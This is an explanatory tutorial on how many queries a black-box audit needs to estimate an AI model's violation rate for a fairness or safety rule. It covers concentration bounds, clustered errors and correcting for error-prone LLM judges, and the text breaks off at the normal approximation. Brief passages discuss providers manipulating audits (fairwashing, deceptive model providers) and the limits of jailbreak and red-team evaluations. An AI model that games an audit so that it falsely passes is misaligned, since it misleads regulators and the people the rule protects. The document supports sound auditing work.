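# How many queries an audit needs: sample-complexity bounds for estimating a model's compliance with a fairness or safety property

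## What a compliance audit estimates and what its guarantee says

A compliance audit of an AI model is an outside check on whether the model follows a stated rule. The rule may concern fairness (a lender's model should approve men and women at similar rates) or safety (a chatbot should not explain how to build a weapon). The auditor usually cannot inspect the model's code or internal parameters, so they send it a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, called queries, and infer from the responses how it behaves on the far larger number of inputs it will receive in use. As with an opinion poll, the auditor has to decide how large the sample should be. The sample complexity of an audit is the number of queries needed to estimate a quantity to a chosen accuracy with a chosen chance of failure.

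Legislators have begun to require checks of this kind. New York City's Local Law 144 mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, according to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026). The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk (*AI Act Documents*). The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. The new date for recruitment systems is 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

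### The running example

Suppose a company sells a recruitment-screening assistant. The assistant takes a job advert and an application, and returns a decision (forward or reject) with a short written reason. One rule is that the reason must never refer to the applicant's age, sex, health or family.

The auditor has two access channels to the assistant, an audit API (a programming interface that the company opens for the audit) and the public web page where job-seekers upload their résumés. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly the same pair in a recruitment case. There, the API has an explicit field for gender, but the résumé portal holds only text, so an auditor using the portal has to guess gender from first names, with a rule that is right for 94.2% of French names. Later sections explain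 how changing channels affects a guarantee. For now, the auditor uses only the audit API, and the company answers honestly.

The query budget is 750, the same as the total budget in the experiments of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. Calls to a model may be cheap, but a person or a program has to judge each response, and expert judgement is slow.

### From one response to a rate

The auditor first gives each response a score, called the loss, which is 1 if the written reason breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. The term comes from machine learning. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) defines a loss function as a measure of how wrong a single prediction is, and the simplest version assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The same mathematics applies when an auditor compares a response with a rule instead of a prediction with a correct answer, because it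 requires only a number between 0 and 1 for each query.

Two averages of this loss matter. Write ℓ(X) for the loss on an application X.

- The true risk is R = E[ℓ(X)], the expected loss when X comes from the population the audit is about. With a loss of 0 or 1 this is simply the violation rate, the share of responses in that population that break the rule. If the assistant words its reason differently each time it sees the same application, the expectation averages over that variation too.
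- The empirical risk is R̂ = (ℓ(X₁) + … + ℓ(Xₙ)) / n, the average over the n queries the auditor actually made. If 60 of the 750 responses break the rule, the empirical risk is 8%.

The auditor wants R and can compute only R̂.

Some properties depend on more than one average. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies the demographic parity gap, which for the assistant would be the share of women it forwards minus the share of men it forwards. The auditor can estimate each share the same way they estimate the violation rate.

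R depends on both the model and the population. Ajarra and Basu note that a large disparity among inputs that almost never occur adds almost nothing to the overall fairness gap. So an assistant could treat applicants over seventy terribly and still have a low violation rate, if few people over seventy apply. The population can also be narrower or wider than a reader assumes. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that set. NIST found pairs of language models that may differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not on the wider set.

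### Reading the guarantee word by word

An auditor would like to conclude that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true violation rate, but this guarantee is easy to misread. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 750 queries are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, which the section on query budgets works out.

"With probability" refers to the draw of the queries. The assistant's violation rate is fixed, though unknown to the auditor. The estimate is random because it depends on which 750 applications the auditor happens to send, and a different draw might have produced 52 violations or 71. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains that every guarantee needs this clause because an estimate is good when the sample represents the population, and nobody can rule out the small chance of drawing a sample that does not.

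An auditor who picks queries by hand has no guarantee of this form, because the guarantee's probability refers to a random draw of queries. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, report that practitioners often test a system on 10 to 50 cases, choosing each based on the last results. This can be a very good way to find faults, but it cannot measure average performance because the tester looks for hard cases.

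The probability 1 − δ, here 95%, describes the procedure. If many auditors each drew their own 750 applications and reported an estimate, at most about one in twenty would be off by more than ε, and no auditor would know whether their own estimate was one of those. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) runs a similar experiment. It treats 9,324 benchmark questions as a complete population, on which the accuracy of the language model phi-4 is already known exactly, then draws a tenth of them at random, 100 times over, and compares the estimates with the truth. The population and the model's accuracy stay the same across draws, and only the sampled questions change.

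A real auditor draws only one sample. Once that sample has given an estimate of 8%, the true rate either lies between 3% and 13% or it does not, so strictly speaking the 95% is no longer a probability about this particular assistant. To get such a probability, the auditor would have to specify how plausible each violation rate was before the audit began. The bound has the advantage of not needing that information, and it holds whatever the true rate is and however the assistant works internally.

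"Within ε" means within five percentage points in either direction, not within 5% of the value. An error of five points is tolerable for a rate near 30% but far too large for a failure that happens once in ten thousand queries, so rare safety failures need a different calculation. The guarantee puts no limit on the error in the unlucky 5% of draws.

The true violation rate, R, is specific to one population, one loss, one version of the assistant and one access channel. If the company retrains the assistant after the audit, R may change, and the old estimate's guarantee does not apply to the new value.

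### Why averages settle

A sample of 750 applications can reveal much about a population of millions because chance errors mostly cancel. Each query raises the estimate a little if it hits a violation and lowers it a little if it does not. The average ends up far from the true rate only if a large number of independent queries err in the same direction, and there are far more ways for a run of queries to come out roughly balanced than badly lopsided.

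If a model breaks a rule exactly half the time, an audit of 10 queries has about a one in nine chance of observing a violation rate that is off by 30 percentage points or more (two violations or fewer, or eight or more). With 100 queries, the chance of an error that large is about one in a billion. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the population, provided the auditor draws each query from it independently and at random.

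Yan and Zhang give the baseline for plain random sampling as a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as many queries.

### One fixed model, or the pick of many

Everything so far concerns one assistant, which the auditor chose before drawing any queries. The auditor reports the assistant's average loss on those queries. Most of the theory that auditors borrow, however, was written for empirical risk minimisation, in which a learner computes the empirical risk of many candidate models and keeps the one with the lowest. A guarantee for a single fixed model does not cover that procedure.

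Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example of a function that makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong on half of the population. The task is to label points between 0 and 1, where the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 otherwise. The function memorises the label of each point in the sample and answers +1 everywhere else, so no candidate can do better on the sample. The law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical risk of a fixed function approaches its true risk, but it doesn't cover this function, which was built from the sample.

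Auditors can make the same mistake without training a model. If an auditor can define any group of applicants after seeing the results, they can choose exactly the 60 applicants whose applications drew a violation. The violation rate in that group is 100%, but this is no evidence about the next applicant.

Milder versions are harder to notice. Say the assistant has twenty configurations, each of which breaks the rule on 10% of applications, and the auditor tests each on a separate set of 750 queries. The best-looking configuration will typically show a violation rate of about 8%, but only by chance, since its true rate is still 10%. The guarantee is also weaker for all twenty estimates together than for any one alone. If each estimate has a 5% chance of missing by more than ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least one misses by that much is 64%.

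The auditor needs uniform convergence here, meaning that the sample's empirical risks must be close to the true risks for every candidate at once, including whichever one is selected. This requires more queries, and a later section gives the number. If the auditor only cares about the selected model, fewer queries are enough, because the auditor can test that model alone on a fresh sample, and it counts as a fixed model with respect to the new queries.

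Some audits do have to search for a model. In what Ajarra and Basu call model reconstruction, the auditor fits a copy of the audited model to its responses and computes the fairness gap from the copy. Their earlier paper, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), considers a company that plans to replace its model. The auditor searches a class of possible replacements for one with the same fairness gap as the original. The proof that this works assumes uniform convergence over the whole class.

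ε also means different things in the two settings. In Sterkenburg's account of learning, ε bounds how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one available. For an auditor of one model, it bounds how far the estimate is from the true value. An auditor who copies a sample-size formula from a learning-theory textbook should check which meaning of ε the formula uses.

### Measuring a rate and passing a model

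Regulators often want a pass-or-fail verdict more than an estimate. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), the auditor typically samples inputs at random, computes the measure, and declares the audit failed if the measure crosses a threshold. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a rule of this form, in which the platform is compliant if the estimated acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group is at least 80% of the other group's.

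Comparing an estimate with a limit in this way ignores the guarantee. Suppose the limit on the assistant's violation rate is 10% and its true rate is 11%. With 750 queries, the estimate will be at or below the limit about one time in five. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) defines a dishonest provider's goal as this same outcome, an estimated gap below the limit when the true gap is above it, but an honest provider can reach it by chance.

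The auditor can fix this by using ε in the verdict. The assistant passes only if the estimate is at or below the limit minus ε, here 5%, and fails only if the estimate is above the limit plus ε, here 15%. An assistant whose true rate exceeds 10% can then pass only if the estimate is more than five points too low, which happens with probability at most δ. Likewise, a compliant assistant fails with probability at most δ. If the estimate falls between the two thresholds, as the 8% estimate does, the auditor must report "undecided" or run more queries. No finite number of queries removes this undecided range entirely, because an assistant whose true rate is almost exactly at the limit will keep producing estimates on both sides of it.

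A pass-or-fail verdict also requires a limit. Ajarra and Basu, in the paper on model updates, object that a valid limit is hard to set in advance without knowing the social setting and the application. This seems right for many rules, and it is a reason to report the estimate and its ε even where the law requires only a pass or fail, because readers can then apply a different limit.

Zhou and colleagues ask for a different kind of verdict, on whether there is any sizeable subgroup on which the system performs below a target. Finding one such subgroup shows that the system fails, but a clean result shows only that this particular search didn't find one. They prove that a clean result certifies the system in the limit of a large budget if the auditor's search method is guaranteed to converge on a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

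## Defining a violation, a population and an independent query

The 8% estimate for the recruitment assistant depends on decisions the auditor makes before sending any queries: which responses count as violations, which applications to draw, and whether to send the same application more than once. The person or program that judges the responses will also misjudge some of them. The sample-size formulas in later sections take the losses as given, so they cannot correct for a poor choice here.

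### From a written rule to a loss

Two careful readers could disagree about whether "we prefer recent graduates" breaks the rule about the assistant's written reasons, or whether "three-year career gap" does when the résumé explains the gap as maternity leave. The auditor should settle such cases in writing before seeing any results, because settling them afterwards can raise or lower the measured violation rate, even unintentionally.

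A rule with several parts also needs a way of combining them. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives each part an indicator, equal to 1 if the response breaks that part, and sets the overall loss to 1 if any indicator is 1. The assistant's rule has four indicators, for age, sex, health and family. Mohandas also allows severity weights. If health counts 3 and the other parts count 1 each, a reason that mentions health and age scores 4 out of 6. Dividing by 6 keeps the loss between 0 and 1, but its average then measures severity rather than the share of responses that break the rule.

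Some responses, such as an empty reason or an error message, fit neither label. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a judge model assigns every response to exactly one of several categories, and a fixed table maps each category to 0 or 1. If an auditor drops these responses instead, the population changes to "applications for which the assistant gave a readable reason".

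### Which population, and with what weights

"The assistant's violation rate" could mean the rate per application, per applicant or per employer. Someone who applies for forty jobs counts forty times in the rate per application and once in the rate per applicant. If the rule protects people from offensive rejections, the rate per application seems the natural choice, and the auditor would sample at random from a log of recent applications.

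Sometimes the auditor has a reason to sample one group more heavily than its share of the population. Suppose a tenth of applications come from people over sixty, and the auditor uses half of the 750 queries on them to learn more about that group. If the assistant breaks the rule on 20% of their applications and on 5% of everyone else's, the plain average will be near 12.5%, although the population's rate is 6.5%. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the first group's rate by 0.1 and the second group's by 0.9, then adds them. The weighted estimate from these 750 queries is about as precise as an estimate from 570 queries drawn evenly from the log.

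Results from hand-picked attack prompts can't be weighted to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often ordinary users send similar prompts. If an auditor writes 200 applications that mention a pregnancy in the first line, and the assistant breaks the rule on 40% of them, that figure describes only those 200 applications. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly argues that an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, needs a stated population of prompts and a stated criterion of success.

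As Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, zero failures on an attack set also put no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, unless the auditor assumes some link between the two. The model's failures may all lie among inputs that ordinary users send constantly and the attack set almost never includes. For example, the assistant might mention age whenever a résumé lists military service, and none of the pregnancy applications would reveal it.

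Kaur also compared two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the attack prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows that the attack sets differ from ordinary traffic, but they may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur could not check this because there was no public collection of real attacks.

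### One response per prompt, or several

Two queries are independent if, given the overall violation rate, knowing the outcome of one doesn't help the auditor predict the outcome of the other. With a language model, the outcome depends on two random draws, the prompt the auditor samples and the response the model generates. Ten responses to one application are not independent because they share a prompt. If that application mentions a serious illness, all ten are more likely than usual to break the rule.

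Statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-class correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Here, a cluster is one prompt with all its responses. ρ is 0 if every application has the same chance of drawing a violation, and 1 if each application either always or never draws one.

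The cost of repeating prompts follows from a short calculation. Take m responses to one prompt, each with variance v, where any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m², which comes to

(v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Independent responses would give v / m. Survey researchers call the extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

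Suppose the auditor sends each of 200 applications ten times and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 responses are equivalent to about 364 independent queries. One response per application would have been equivalent to 200, so the other 1,800 responses added only about 164. More repeats of the same applications could never raise the total above 200 / 0.5 = 400.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, found a correlation this damaging. It collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, because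 users there rarely repeat a prompt.

An auditor can estimate ρ by submitting each application twice in a small pilot. For a 0/1 loss, ρ is 1 − D / (2R(1 − R)), where R is the violation rate and D is the share of applications whose two responses get different losses. If R is 8% and D is about 7%, ρ is about 0.5.

If new prompts are freely available, the best plan is to collect one response to each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves this for its own estimator, and the same algebra applies to a violation rate. When the total number of responses is fixed, repeating prompts increases the variance due to differences between prompts and leaves the variance due to differences among responses to the same prompt unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives similar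 advice based on data. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so it recommends adding questions before adding rewordings.

Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive. A standard result in survey sampling gives the best number of responses per prompt as the square root of (c(1 − ρ) / ρ), where c is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of one more judged response. If a realistic application costs nine times as much as a judged response and ρ is 0.5, the auditor should take three responses to each application. Repeats also help find harmful responses that a prompt produces only once in thousands of tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that single responses miss these. The section on rare failures covers them further.

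Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the second kind of chance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to one. Its expected score is 67% at the normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always gives its likelier answer. An audit at temperature zero would likewise measure different behavior from what applicants encounter at the normal temperature.

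### Clustered standard errors

Clusters also form when different prompts share an origin. An auditor might write 30 applications and change the names and job titles to make 750. For benchmarks built from templates, Kaur calculates that 25 prompts per template with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 750 applications would then provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. Kaur adds that a tester who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

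Real clusters vary in size, so auditors usually let the data determine the correction. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and for independent queries with a 0/1 loss it is √(R̂(1 − R̂) / n). Miller's clustered version is

SE² (clustered) = SE² (independent) + (1 / n²) × the sum of (ℓᵢ − R̂)(ℓⱼ − R̂),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses within the same cluster. If responses in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

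Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each math problem in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A standard error three times too small makes the sample look nine times as large as it is. A Python library described in *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors from ordinary evaluation files.

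The effective sample size is useful for planning, but it describes a variance rather than a count of real queries. Kaur therefore warns against using it in exact binomial formulas, which assume a whole number of independent trials. For a strict guarantee, the auditor can average the ten losses for each application and treat the 200 averages as independent values between 0 and 1. This method ignores any precision gained from the repeats, but it needs no estimate of ρ.

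The published result must also state the unit it counts. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one unit gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

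### When the judge makes mistakes

So far each loss has been correct. In practice the auditor may have a language model judge most of the responses, and two numbers describe how well it does. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of compliant responses that it passes. The rate the auditor observes is then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

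If the true violation rate is 2% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, it correctly flags 1.8% of responses and wrongly flags 2.94%. The observed rate is therefore 4.7%. The judge would flag about 36 of 750 responses, and 22 of those flags would be false alarms. More queries don't fix this, because the average converges to 4.7% rather than 2%. The guarantee from the first section still holds, but it applies to the share of responses this judge flags.

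The judge's mistakes can make the observed violation rate too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of mistake balance, which is 23% for this judge. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above. The judge therefore overstates the violation rate most for very safe models.

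Some current judges are far worse than this one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen ensemble of judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, a model with a true violation rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 39%. The benchmark's responses came from jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards, and responses to such prompts are unusually hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges validated on ordinary harmful responses became unreliable on responses to attacks. A judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the population of responses it is judging, so an auditor can't simply copy them from the judge's documentation.

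A model judge may also apply its own rule. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their built-in one. Asking the same judge again adds little information. In one test in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

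Human labels are a better standard, but they are sometimes wrong. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 74 responses that a person marked as successful attacks but the automated judge did not. Reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled them and decided that the person had been wrong about 16.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation above for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

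corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If this judge had produced the 60 flags in 750 responses, the corrected rate would be (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 5.7%. The auditor has to learn the error rates from responses that both a person and the judge have labelled, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p) / n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

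Here p is the observed rate over n machine-labelled responses, R is the true rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of compliant and violating responses with human labels. If the judge is no better than chance, the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is 0 and the correction is undefined.

In prediction-powered inference, the auditor instead takes the judge's rate on the machine-labelled responses and subtracts its average error on the human-labelled ones. Suppose the judge flags 26 of 550 responses, or 4.7%. On another 200, drawn at random from the same population, it flags 9 and a person finds 4 violations, so the judge's rate is 2.5 points too high. The corrected rate is 2.2%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds λ times the difference between the judge's rates on the 550 and on the 200. The auditor chooses λ to minimise the variance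 of the estimate, so a poor judge gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for both methods and proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. The table applies the formulas to the judge above, assuming a true rate of 2% and that a person labels 200 of the 750 responses.

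| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Human labels alone that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge, all 750 | +2.7 | 0.8 | none, because of the bias |
| 200 human labels, no judge | 0 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | near 0 | 1.8 | 63 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 1.5 | 83 |
| PPI++ | near 0 | 0.9 | 263 |

Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. The judge disagrees with the person on 3.1% of responses, which is more often than violations occur, so its errors are harder to estimate than the violation rate itself. PPI++ helps, but its 550 machine labels are equivalent to only 63 extra human labels, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 100. If the true violation rate were 30%, unlimited machine labels from the same judge would make 200 human labels as informative as about 870. The figures for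 the 2% case are rough because 200 random responses contain only about four violations.

Experiments with real judges also give mixed results. Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena for each of three pairs of models, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and kept a random 10% of the human votes for the correction. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals based on the raw judge contained the true win rate 0% of the time in the worst cases. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give widths of roughly 0.23 to 0.26 by the usual formula, so judges this weak seem to have added no precision. Lee and colleagues also found no gain in precision on Chatbot Arena from any of the seven judges they tried with Rogan–Gladen, though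 on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

Rogan–Gladen does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference when an auditor adds known violations to the human-labelled set. An auditor may want to do this because four violations are too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity well. Lee and colleagues show that adding them biases prediction-powered inference but not Rogan–Gladen, provided the judge detects the added violations at the same rate as natural ones.

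An auditor who reuses error rates from another model can badly violate that condition. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but Rogan–Gladen with one shared set of error rates estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval of 19 to 49 points less. The judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers than the second's. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's error rates again whenever the company updates the assistant.

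*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, points out that a reported violation rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate until human labels show how many violations the judge misses. It adds that the auditor must measure the judge's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches, in the same unit as the violation rate, so sensitivity per type of fault cannot be used to correct a rate per response.

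For a pass-or-fail verdict, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects the limit instead of the estimate. If the assistant's true violation rate were at the 10% limit, the judge in the example would flag 11.7%, so the pass threshold starts there. The auditor then lowers it to allow for chance variation in the machine-labelled sample and in the judge's estimated error rates. With 550 machine labels, and 12 violations among 200 human labels, the assistant passes only if the judge flags less than about 8.5%. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 10% then has a near 5% chance of passing, though the calculation uses a normal approximation that Feng and colleagues say may be poor for rare failures.

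Their condition for the judge to be worth using is hard to meet. If the assistant's true rate is 6%, this judge with unlimited machine labels is only slightly better than the 200 human labels alone, and at 2% it is worse. They also require the auditor to choose the judge on separate data, for the same reason that the best-looking of the twenty configurations needed a fresh sample.

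## How many queries one compliance rate needs

After settling the rule, the population and the judge, an auditor who can draw queries independently has to choose the number of queries, n. The 750 queries in the running example come from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Auditors usually start from it because it requires no knowledge of the assistant's violation rate. For a loss of 0 or 1, though, other methods give the same guarantee with about half as many queries, and with far fewer if violations are uncommon. All the methods below assume that the auditor fixes n in advance and does not stop early because the results look good.

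### Hoeffding's inequality

The proof starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity Y is never negative, the probability that Y is at least a is at most E[Y] / a, for any a > 0. For example, if the average income in a town is £30,000, no more than a tenth of its people can earn £300,000 or more.

Applied directly to a count of violations, Markov's inequality is weak. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of ten flips of a fair coin. Markov's bound on the chance of eight or more heads is 5/8, but the true chance is about 5.5%. The bound on an average also stays the same however many flips there are. Hoeffding's proof gets a much better result by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the sum:

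1. Let S be the sum of ℓ(Xᵢ) − R over the n queries. The estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when S ≥ nε.
2. For any λ > 0, this is the same event as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, its probability is at most E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnε).
3. Because the queries are independent, E[exp(λS)] is a product of n equal factors, one per query. Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) for any loss between 0 and 1.
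4. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This holds for every λ, so the auditor can pick the best one, λ = 4ε, which gives exp(−2nε²).

The same argument bounds the chance that the estimate is too low. Adding the two gives

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the query budget:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Step 3 fails if the queries are dependent. According to the textbook, the average of dependent losses may never converge to its expectation. However, the inequality still holds if the auditor draws applications from a finite log and never draws the same one twice, because after a run of high losses, the losses left in the log are lower on average.

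The table gives the budget for several values of ε and δ, rounded up.

| Accuracy ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 | 381 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

Halving ε quadruples the number of queries needed, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it by only 44%, because the bound on the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of queries. Chebyshev's inequality, an older bound based on the variance alone, requires 2,000 queries for ε = δ = 0.05 and 10,000 if δ falls to 0.01.

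A regulator who only wants to avoid passing a bad model needs protection only against estimates that are too low. This removes the 2 inside the logarithm, so 600 queries are enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of queries needed when violations are uncommon. The 8 in step 3 comes from the maximum variance of a loss between 0 and 1, which is 1/4. Only a loss that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time reaches that maximum. If the assistant breaks the rule on 5% of applications, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum.

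Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, V. In the version given by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, who derive it from a closely related inequality of Bennett's, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R ≤ R̂ + √(2V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n).

For large n the last term is negligible, and the margin is about 2√V times Hoeffding's. With a violation rate of 5%, that is less than half of Hoeffding's margin. At that rate, a two-sided guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires 187 queries instead of 738 for ε = 0.05, and 3,747 instead of 18,445 for ε = 0.01. At a rate of 50%, the last term raises the number of queries slightly, from 738 to 787 for ε = 0.05.

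The auditor doesn't know V, however, since it depends on the rate they are trying to estimate. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound replaces V with the variance of the observed losses, Vₙ:

R ≤ R̂ + √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof first shows that the true standard deviation is unlikely to be much larger than the observed one, then substitutes that upper limit into the previous inequality. Each step can fail, so the proof allots half of δ to each. The last term is therefore larger than in the previous inequality, at 8.7 percentage points for 100 queries and 0.9 points for 1,000.

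The empirical Bernstein bound is most useful for losses that take values between 0 and 1, such as severity scores or the average of ten responses to one application. If 1,000 severity scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Hoeffding's.

For a loss of 0 or 1, the auditor can do better because the violation rate determines the variance. One way is the kl inequality, which measures the distance between two rates a and b by

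kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than the largest R for which kl(R̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n. This R has no closed-form formula, but a computer can find it by binary search. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* shows that this bound is never looser than Hoeffding's and is much tighter when the observed rate is near zero. The kl inequality also holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1, but it can be very loose when their variance is small, because it does not account for variance.

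### The exact interval

With independent queries and a loss of 0 or 1, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so the auditor can calculate its probabilities directly instead of bounding them. This is the idea behind the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the auditor sees x violations in n queries, the upper bound U is the solution of

P(at most x violations in n queries, if the true rate is U) = δ.

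If the true violation rate were above U, the probability of seeing x or fewer violations would be less than δ. For a two-sided interval, the auditor uses δ/2 for each bound and finds the lower one from the probability of seeing x or more violations.

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds for every n and every true rate. It is slightly conservative because counts are whole numbers, so the chance of error is usually below 5% rather than exactly 5%. The method doesn't apply to fractional losses.

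*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses the interval to bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. At temperature 0.7, no harmful responses appeared, so the lower bound was zero. At temperature 1.0, there were four, and the bounds jumped each time one appeared. The upper bound falls between violations, so an auditor watching it might be tempted to stop when it is low, which would invalidate the guarantee.

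### The normal approximation and its failures

Many evaluation reports use a simpler interval,

R̂ ± 1.96 √(R̂(1 − R̂) / n),

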